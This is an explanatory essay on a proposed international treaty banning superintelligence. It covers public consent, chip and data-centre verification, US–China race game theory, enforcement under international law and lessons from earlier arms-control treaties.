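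Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, put the figures at 63%, 19% and 2%, with 16% not sure. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost identical, so it doesn't seem to depend much on the exact answer options. But someone who finds the pace too fast may still want superintelligence eventually. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 57% said AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

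### Do people vote on it?

In September 2026, a new group founded by the politician Alex Bores polled 1,502 registered voters. Supporters of both parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 2% of voters, or about one in 14 of that group, also put AI among their two most important issues. The other 25% may think no politician can do anything about it, or perhaps "likely" was an easy answer to an abstract question.

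Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither could do a good job. A government can therefore learn very little from an election about whether people consent to superintelligence.

Weakly held opinions can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the Statement, recalls hearing colleagues say, "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop the company from building it. A developer could spend heavily on such a campaign just before a decisive vote, perhaps with help from an unusually persuasive AI. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring two votes several years apart. Sweden's parliament must similarly pass constitutional amendments twice, with an election in between.

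### Four ways to ask

A treaty would need consent when states accept the ban and again when they lift it. The Statement concerns the second consent. A parliament would not agree to superintelligence by ratifying a conditional ban, so drafters would have to require a separate decision to lift it.

Polls are cheap and can in principle include people whose governments never consult them. A random sample of 2,000 people from the whole world would contain about 350 Indians, 350 Chinese and 85 Americans, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But whoever writes the question strongly influences the answer, and people in repressive states may not answer frankly. Finke finds public support for limits plausible in countries with data, such as the United States and Britain, but notes that data are sparse in most countries. Polls could show that consent is missing, but they are a poor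 way to give it because respondents have no warning that their answers will decide anything.

**Ratification by parliaments** is the normal way to join a treaty, and it makes identifiable politicians responsible. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must agree. Requiring the same majority to lift the ban would be a reasonable reading of "strong" support, although 34 of 100 senators could then keep the ban in place. In China, the decision belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, whose members do not face competitive elections. Its approval would bind China under international law without showing what Chinese people want. People in states outside the treaty would have no say.

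The public might accept a treaty more readily than legislators assume. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 US adults and found a bipartisan majority for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. But ordinary people would give up much less under that ban than under one on superintelligence.

A referendum gives each voter a direct say, and the campaign gives people time and a reason to think about the question. But a referendum also reduces a complicated choice to yes or no, so the wording matters as much as it does in a poll. Neither the United States nor China holds national referendums. If states organised a worldwide one anyway, more than a third of the people it covered would live in India and China. Drafters could require a majority of countries as well as a majority of voters, just as Swiss constitutional changes need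 a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters.

In a **citizens' assembly**, organisers choose a group by lottery, and its members hear experts and discuss the question for weeks or months. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law, and about two thirds of voters then backed a change in the 2018 referendum. In 2021 a global assembly of 100 people discussed the climate crisis. This method comes closest to informed consent, because members can question the experts and reject a badly framed choice. But 100 people can't give permission for eight billion, and whoever picks the experts can steer the result.

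The methods would work better together. A global assembly could draft the question, and each country could then answer it by referendum or a parliamentary supermajority. Polls could check whether governments were reporting their people's views honestly. Some governments would still refuse to put the question to a vote. A vote in the UN General Assembly would not fix this, because governments cast the votes there, and Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's.

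If a country has not asked its people, a treaty could count that as a refusal, which would let one dictator keep the ban in force for everyone. Or it could ignore such countries and require, say, consent from states with three quarters of the world's population. Superintelligence could then be developed even though two billion people who share the risk had never been asked.

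## Could inspectors tell whether states were complying?

A conditional ban might last for decades before scientists and the public agreed to lift it. Throughout that time, the United States and China would each want evidence, rather than just a promise, that the other was keeping the agreement.

### Why checking starts with chips

Building a frontier model takes skilled people, algorithms, data and computing power. A person can carry an algorithm across a border in their head, and anyone can copy a dataset without the owner noticing. Chips are easier to track. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, and frontier training takes thousands of them, which need a building, power and cooling.

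Very few companies can make AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. That memory also makes AI chips easy to tell apart from phone chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure monitored chips are not misused. Most of the eight proposals they compared focus on preventing misuse. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as dangerous systems need less computing power.

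### Finding the chips that already exist

Under MIRI's draft, owners would declare their chips and officials would compare the declarations with manufacturers' and dealers' sales records. Much of this could be done today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and the sites Epoch AI has mapped hold only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips are even harder to track. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

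Complete sales records would show a rival what a state's military and intelligence agencies had bought. The MIRI plan therefore gives full records only to each country's own authorities, and foreign inspectors could check samples.

An appendix to the draft gives authorities a deadline for bringing clusters of each size under monitoring, and rates the methods that foreign inspectors could use.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power data | Physical inspection |
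|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines roughly match the time that the smallest cluster in each band would need to complete an illegal training run. Larger clusters in the same band could finish sooner. A secret cluster of 900 chips could finish one in 13 days, while the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. The draft also allows two years for the smallest clusters, which conflicts with its Article V, where the limit is 120 days for everything. Two years seems more realistic.

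### Tracking new chips

Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. Chip inspections would mainly expose commercial secrets, such as production volumes and customers' names. China's chip industry would have to accept the same monitoring as TSMC.

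Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If much simpler chips became good enough, secret factories would become more plausible, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

Tracking chips after delivery is less advanced. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) discusses a proposal in which a chip answers coded messages from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. The method would be of little use unless manufacturers built it into most new chips. Existing chips would need a software update, which owners could refuse. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined state.

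### Watching from outside

Satellite images already reveal large data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI used land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Meta's 691-megawatt Prometheus site in Ohio. Such monitoring would expose few new secrets, because rival states already photograph each other's territory. The MIRI draft would forbid parties from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding sites from them.

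Inspectors can recognise a large site by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd beside such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles the rooftop equipment on hospitals and hotels. An automated image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

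Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They draw this power day and night, whereas most businesses use far less after closing, so an undeclared cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out. Utilities already search for loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing readings at different points in the grid.

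A cluster that shares a meter with a large business is harder to spot. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask one with 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If they visit a fraction *f* of the candidate sites, the chance of missing all *k* hidden clusters is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ. In Parshall's example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is spread over 131 clusters. Visiting 2.26% of the sites, or about 5,300 over two years, gives

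(1 − 0.0226)¹³¹ ≈ 5%,

which is a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Computing in the hidden run | Visits a year if every cluster has 16 chips | Visits a year in the hardest case for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The length of the two-year window doesn't matter much, because a run that had to finish in one year instead of two would need twice as many clusters, and the same number of visits a year would find one about as often.

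Parshall's figures don't extend down to the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would need only about two such clusters, and by the same formula inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspection is therefore poorly suited to enforcing a low limit, though it is a good way to catch a large project split into many pieces.

The figures also assume that every visit to the right building succeeds, that no one generates their own power, and that no one falsifies the meter readings. These assumptions are reasonable for an American company hiding from the American government, but a government running a secret project would control the meters. Other states would then depend on challenge inspections of suspected sites. The MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours but allows at most 20 such visits a year in each country. If inspectors chose those sites at random,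 they would have about a 2% chance of finding one of the 131 clusters in two years, so they would need a tip about where to look.

### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips, but the count doesn't show whether those chips are training a new model or running an old one. The reliable methods today are crude: people on site, tamper-proof cameras and, as a last resort, cutting the power. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that physical access can often replace them. That access would put a state's secrets at risk, since foreign inspectors would be working next to machines that hold unreleased models, customers' data and perhaps military plans. The MIRI draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, but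 those are the sites where a rival would most expect cheating.

A power meter is much less intrusive. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Ordinary use of a finished model produces a less regular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of samples. A day has 288 samples, so a data centre that was not training a model would still set off about three alarms a day. They therefore combined the samples into one test of the whole day, which reduced false alarms to about one day in a thousand.

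They also tested detection against operators who tried to disguise their training. Within a day, the combined test caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest. But in small-scale experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model, so cheating this way would be expensive.

These results come from simulated power readings, because the team had no real data centre to measure. Some innocent computing work also has a regular rhythm, so an inspector who saw one would still have to ask what was running. The method also doesn't show how much training is taking place, which matters because the MIRI draft permits small training runs.

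The more precise methods are still research:

- **On-chip mechanisms** are circuits or software that record what a chip does, limit its speed or stop it unless the authorities renew a licence. Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around those on current chips.
- **Rerunning** means that the operator declares each job and inspectors repeat a random sample to see whether the results match. They need the operator's code and data to do this, so both sides must trust the computers that hold them.
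- **Network taps** record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design that requires no processor trusted by both sides. A demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups more than 20 mechanisms into six layers, each with one mechanism for every part of verification. If a state evaded one layer, the others could still detect the violation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the MIRI researcher Cankaya sketches a system that governments could add to existing data centres and invites engineers to point out its flaws.

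In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) argue that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in each data centre and a shared facility, checked by both sides, to run the sensitive computations. They are less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, so a red line on autonomous weapons might be harder to verify than a ban on superintelligence.

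### Checking a ban on research

Better training methods may begin with a few people working at a whiteboard and running small experiments, which satellites cannot photograph. The MIRI draft therefore has inspectors monitor the researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work or who now work in related fields, keep track of where these people work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would be offered asylum, and employers could not enforce contracts that forbade whistleblowers to speak.

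A representative of the researcher's own government may sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. This would reassure a government that feared the officials were trying to recruit its scientists or learn its secrets, but it would also discourage a frightened witness from saying anything useful.

Scher and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They added up the contributors named in publications on six leading models and got 2,708. Because some companies publish no such lists, they raised the estimate to about 5,000 for the top companies. The number who are critical is probably in the hundreds. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory put the number he would trust with a huge computing budget at under 150. At the high end, about 70,000 people attend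 the top AI conferences.

This is a sensible count of the people building frontier models in 2025. It is weaker evidence about who could discover a more efficient method, since that person might be a mathematician or a student. Scher and colleagues accept that a project exploring an alternative to today's methods might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

AI agents make the estimate less reassuring, because a secret project could employ fewer people. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 days of agent work to one of human work, 49 people could do the work of 200 if both kinds of day were worth the same. An agent's day is not worth that much yet, but each person who is no longer needed is one fewer potential whistleblower. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others (an invented figure). With 200 members, the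 chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%,

while with 49 members it is about 63%. Agents may also let less skilled people do useful research, so inspectors would have to watch more people.

Agents need chips, so if they work in a declared data centre, inspectors could examine records of what they did. A ban on research would then depend partly on checking how finished models are used, which is harder. It would be unwise to sign a treaty today that relied on their 2025 headcount.

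### How large could a hidden project be?

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that a single hidden project could have at most about a million chips. They start with the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company and assume that further work would account for most of them. They also assume that one project owns all the rest, which is unlikely. More usefully, they conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried hard to conceal it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

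At the speeds in the MIRI timetable, 10,000 chips would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would take 12 days. Even the smaller site could match the training compute of most 2026 Claude models before inspectors had worked through many leads. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how soon anyone would find such a site. That would depend largely on intelligence agencies, whose abilities are hard to judge from public information.

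Construction and repairs may reveal a hidden site even if its appearance does not. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site might escape detection once it was running, but satellite monitoring of shipyards and cable-laying vessels would have a much better chance of detecting it earlier. Repairs are the main obstacle to such a site. When Meta trained a large model in 2024, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time, according to Rahman. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about two failures an hour. Underground sites would be easier to repair, but perhaps also easier to find after construction.

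Developers could also spread training over many small clusters. Rahman calls this a growing gap in enforcement, but thinks that chip registries, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together close it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

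More efficient methods would weaken every check based on a project's size. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years and would be hard to find by satellite. The MIRI draft aims to prevent this by restricting research, but those restrictions are the hardest part of the draft for inspectors to check.

### What nuclear inspectors can measure

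The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspectors could use similar cameras and seals at data centres. But nuclear inspectors can also test the material itself. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and inspectors can weigh them, measure how enriched the uranium is and find traces in dust. A chip that has just finished an illegal training run looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions. The trained model is a file, and a state could copy it to another country before the inspectors arrived.

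Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb requires. The IAEA puts the amount at about eight kilograms of plutonium, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium is in a form ready to use. No one can set an equivalent target for AI, because no one knows how much computing power a superintelligence would require.

Even with these advantages, the IAEA has needed help from national intelligence services to find undeclared nuclear work. In the early 1990s, information from member states led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

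## Could the treaty be enforced, and would states stay in it?

Inspectors caught North Korea hiding nuclear work, but it still built nuclear weapons. Detection helps only if cheating would leave a state worse off, or if the state never wanted to cheat. For a treaty on superintelligence, whether either condition holds depends mainly on what the United States and China each expect to gain from racing to build it.

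### When is racing the best choice?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the problem as a game between two countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to proceed carefully or race at the expense of safety. The country that reaches AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either races, both suffer an expected loss *c*, because the resulting AI is more dangerous.

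Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30% (the numbers are invented). Two careful countries each expect 60. If only one races, it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 before subtracting *c*, and its rival expects 44. The table shows what one country expects when both think they will probably control what they build (*c* = 10) and when both fear disaster (*c* = 40).

| One country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 40 |
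|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Race | Careful | 66 | 36 |
| Careful | Race | 34 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, a country does better by racing whether its rival is careful (66 against 60) or also races (50 against 34). Both countries therefore race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country would keep a promise to hold back.

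When *c* is 40, a country that breaks mutual restraint drops from 60 to 36, so neither country has a reason to break it. But if its rival is already racing, a country still does better by racing too (20) than by holding back (4). Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

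One game becomes the other when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 0.2 × 80 = 16 here. A country does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above 16/*c*. That threshold is 80% when *c* is 20 and 40% when *c* is 40. So if both governments fear a disaster more, their inspectors can be less certain that the other side is complying.

The RAND model assumes that both governments fear disaster equally. If Washington put *c* at 10 and Beijing put it at 40, Washington would race, and Beijing, expecting this, would race too, so persuading only one government is not enough. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added more than 16 points of expected damage, a country would do better to stay careful even when its rival was racing.

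A ban on superintelligence would also require more restraint than the careful pace in the model, which still gives each country an even chance of the prize. If years of waiting cut the value of mutual restraint from 60 to 40, its margin over cheating in the last column would shrink from 24 points to 4.

Abraham and colleagues also model countries choosing repeatedly between racing and a careful pace until one of them reaches AGI. Each country can punish another for cheating by racing from then on. This threat can hold an agreement together if the careful pace leaves countries better off in the meantime, if they can see each other's choices, and if AGI is probably still some way off. If AGI could arrive in the next round, there may be no time left to punish cheating.

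### Which game are the United States and China playing?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. On the numbers above, that is right if both governments think disaster is likely enough and trust each other to comply, but it isn't obvious that either does.

The gap between American and Chinese models is small. Finke uses a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two enforced the pause globally.

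An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, since it preserves the balance of power. This is partly right, because neither side in a close race can count on winning, but a burst of speed also gives a bigger advantage. If being the only careful country cut its chance of winning to 10% instead of 30%, the turning point in the game would rise from 16 to 32, and the two governments would have to fear disaster twice as much before restraint became stable.

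So far the American and Chinese governments have behaved as if in a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then, signs of concern have appeared in both countries. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites the American executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary government access to models before release, and the Shanghai AI Lab's rule that developers test for extreme risks first. But testing is a smaller sacrifice than stopping, so these steps show only that people in both countries see some danger. The two governments have also begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development.

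Some company leaders describe a situation closer to the coordination game. According to Finke, at the 2026 World Economic Forum the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

### Export controls, sanctions and disputes

The mildest tool in the MIRI draft is to deny countries outside the agreement AI chips and the machines that make them. This would put real pressure on a country without a chip industry. It would have much less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips, and almost none on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

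The next step is sanctions: trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Sanctions have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but North Korea continued its nuclear programme after the Security Council imposed sanctions over its first nuclear test in 2006. Neither case is a good guide to punishing the United States or China, since each has a veto in the Security Council and an economy that its trading partners can't easily do without.

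If one member suspects another of a violation, Article XI of the draft requires the suspected state to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues want answers fast enough that worried states will wait for them before acting alone. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complainant, it can take the matter to the Executive Council, which may order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

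This could work well against Brazil or France. But the United States and China could presumably each veto a council finding against themselves, so a dispute between the two would in practice be a negotiation.

### "Protective actions"

Article XII covers a project that continues despite all this. If a state has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, it may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them in a military strike. The target may be a company or a government, inside or outside the agreement.

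The draft sets conditions on this power. Except in emergencies, states must try other methods first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians, annex no territory and stop once the threat is gone. The attacker must also explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

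That review comes too late to prevent a mistake. The attacking state judges the evidence itself and doesn't need the council's permission. Under the draft's presumption about intent, a country could cite a secret training run costing a few million dollars as grounds for an attack, although it would still have to show that force was proportionate.

The obvious objection is that enforcing such a clause could start a nuclear war. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, or the United States bombed one in Inner Mongolia, the attacked state would probably decide how to respond without regard to Article XII. It might not believe that the attack was limited, particularly if the data centre also served its armed forces. A leader who expected such a strike might also threaten nuclear retaliation in advance, which would make enforcement even more dangerous.

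Scher and colleagues accept that protective actions are escalatory, but argue that states already use force when they feel sufficiently threatened, with or without a treaty. They would rather spell this out than leave it unspoken, as most agreements do, because a state that knows what will provoke an attack can avoid it, and because written conditions make the power to use force harder to abuse. They expect leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence to accept limited military action as a last resort, and they think the threat must exist to deter leaders who don't believe in the danger.

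The argument about clarity is a good one, but it is much stronger for weak states than for nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, all of which targeted countries without nuclear weapons. If the United States and China joined the treaty, their combined threat might well deter a third country without a nuclear arsenal. But it is hard to believe that either would bomb the other over a training run, so the threat of force is unlikely to deter them.

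The punishment in the RAND game, in which each side races if the other does, would restrain the two main members. This threat is believable because racing is each side's best reply to a rival that races. Carrying it out would also destroy the treaty and cause the race that both wanted to avoid.

Scher and colleagues mention some less violent options that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. These measures would make a sudden breakout harder without bombing. But each government would have to accept that its rival could turn off much of its AI during a crisis, perhaps one over Taiwan that was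 unrelated to superintelligence.

### What international law already allows

Many of the milder measures need no new treaty. A state may generally refuse to sell chips or issue visas, subject to any trade agreements it has signed. A state may also respond to another's breach of an obligation towards it by suspending some of its own obligations to that state, as long as the response is proportionate and doesn't involve force. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise military action, provided no permanent member vetoes the decision.

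Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* bases the legal case for coordinated action on existing principles: due diligence, the prevention of harm across borders and the protection of life. Due diligence means that a state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Mexico could already use this principle to complain about a reckless laboratory in California. But the principle sets no compute limit, and governments would dispute what care is reasonable because experts disagree so widely about the risk.

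Existing law gives much less support to a military strike. The UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The MIRI draft extends self-defence further, to preventing a technology from existing, but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The International Court of Justice applies the ban on force to all weapons, whatever their technology, according to an article in Just Security, so the ban covers a missile strike on a data centre.

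A state that signed the draft would arguably have consented to such strikes on its own territory, but a state that refused to sign would not have, and the members' promise not to retaliate would not bind it. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", and Article XII is where they most need legal help.

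The Iranian precedent has since become more awkward. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), the organisers of a letter signed by more than 100 US-based experts call that attack a clear violation of the UN Charter. Governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but that doesn't mean the law permits it.

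### Six earlier treaties

Supporters of a ban often point out that states have given up dangerous technologies before. The table covers six attempts.

| Treaty | What it banned or limited | Who stayed out | Who cheated or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The size, guns and total tonnage of major warships in five navies | Germany and the Soviet Union | Japan and Italy built oversized cruisers; Japan gave notice in 1934 |
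| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to new states | India, Pakistan and Israel | Iraq and Libya had secret programmes; North Korea left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences in the United States and Soviet Union | Not open to others | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar; the United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | Israel and a few others | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme; nobody has left |
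| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Nobody | Some Chinese factories illegally made a banned gas in the 2010s; nobody has left |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Iran and North Korea, among others | No confirmed use in war; nobody has left |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these treaties. Its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. The MIRI draft shares this method, and chip controls could create a similar incentive to join. The protocol's rich members also paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and a fund could similarly share the benefits of permitted AI. But manufacturers could replace the old refrigerants with ones that worked just as well,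 while a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has no such substitute for superintelligence.

The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon before armies depend on it, even without inspections. That is encouraging for a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. But the comparison is weak, because blinding lasers had little military value, armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, and they could keep their laser rangefinders.

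The Non-Proliferation Treaty had to prevent the spread of something far more valuable, nuclear weapons. Most countries have never built them, and the treaty is probably part of the reason. It offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections, much as the MIRI draft lets members keep supervised chips. However, the treaty allowed the five states that already had nuclear weapons to keep them. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the strongest states from the start, and it would fail if even one state left and built superintelligence, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

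The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer match in this respect. Two hostile superpowers gave up a possible military advantage in a technology that neither had mastered, and the agreement lasted 30 years. George W. Bush withdrew the United States partly because the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". An agreement between Washington and Beijing could fail for the same reason if a third country began to build up its computing power. Scher and colleagues insist on global enforcement for this reason.

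The biological convention mainly shows how hard a ban can be to enforce. It has no inspectors, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had violated it. The United States and Russia still accuse each other of cheating. Governments found it easy to hide forbidden work in ordinary laboratories, and a ban on research into AI algorithms would have the same weakness.

The Washington treaty resembles a compute cap because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, which only had to stay below 10,000 tons each. Navies then built many cruisers at or just above that size. AI developers would have the same reason to do many training runs just below a limit. The treaty still slowed the race in battleships for about 14 years, and a similar delay in AI would be worthwhile if researchers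 used the time well.

### Leaving the agreement

Japan and the United States left their treaties legally, by giving notice. Most arms-control treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of a country, and the country decides for itself whether they have. The required notice is three months under the biological convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, six under the missile treaty, and twelve under the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. (Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which seems to be a mistake.)

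Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not entirely prevent states from leaving the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, a state can sometimes leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty because of that same danger. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, might acquire enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and start to build a data centre for them. The members would need to be free to train again before it caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave them bound while the outsider overtook them. Four months would be fairly short but not extraordinary, since about 28% of 86 agreements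 in an earlier study had notice periods that short or shorter. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would omit the clause.

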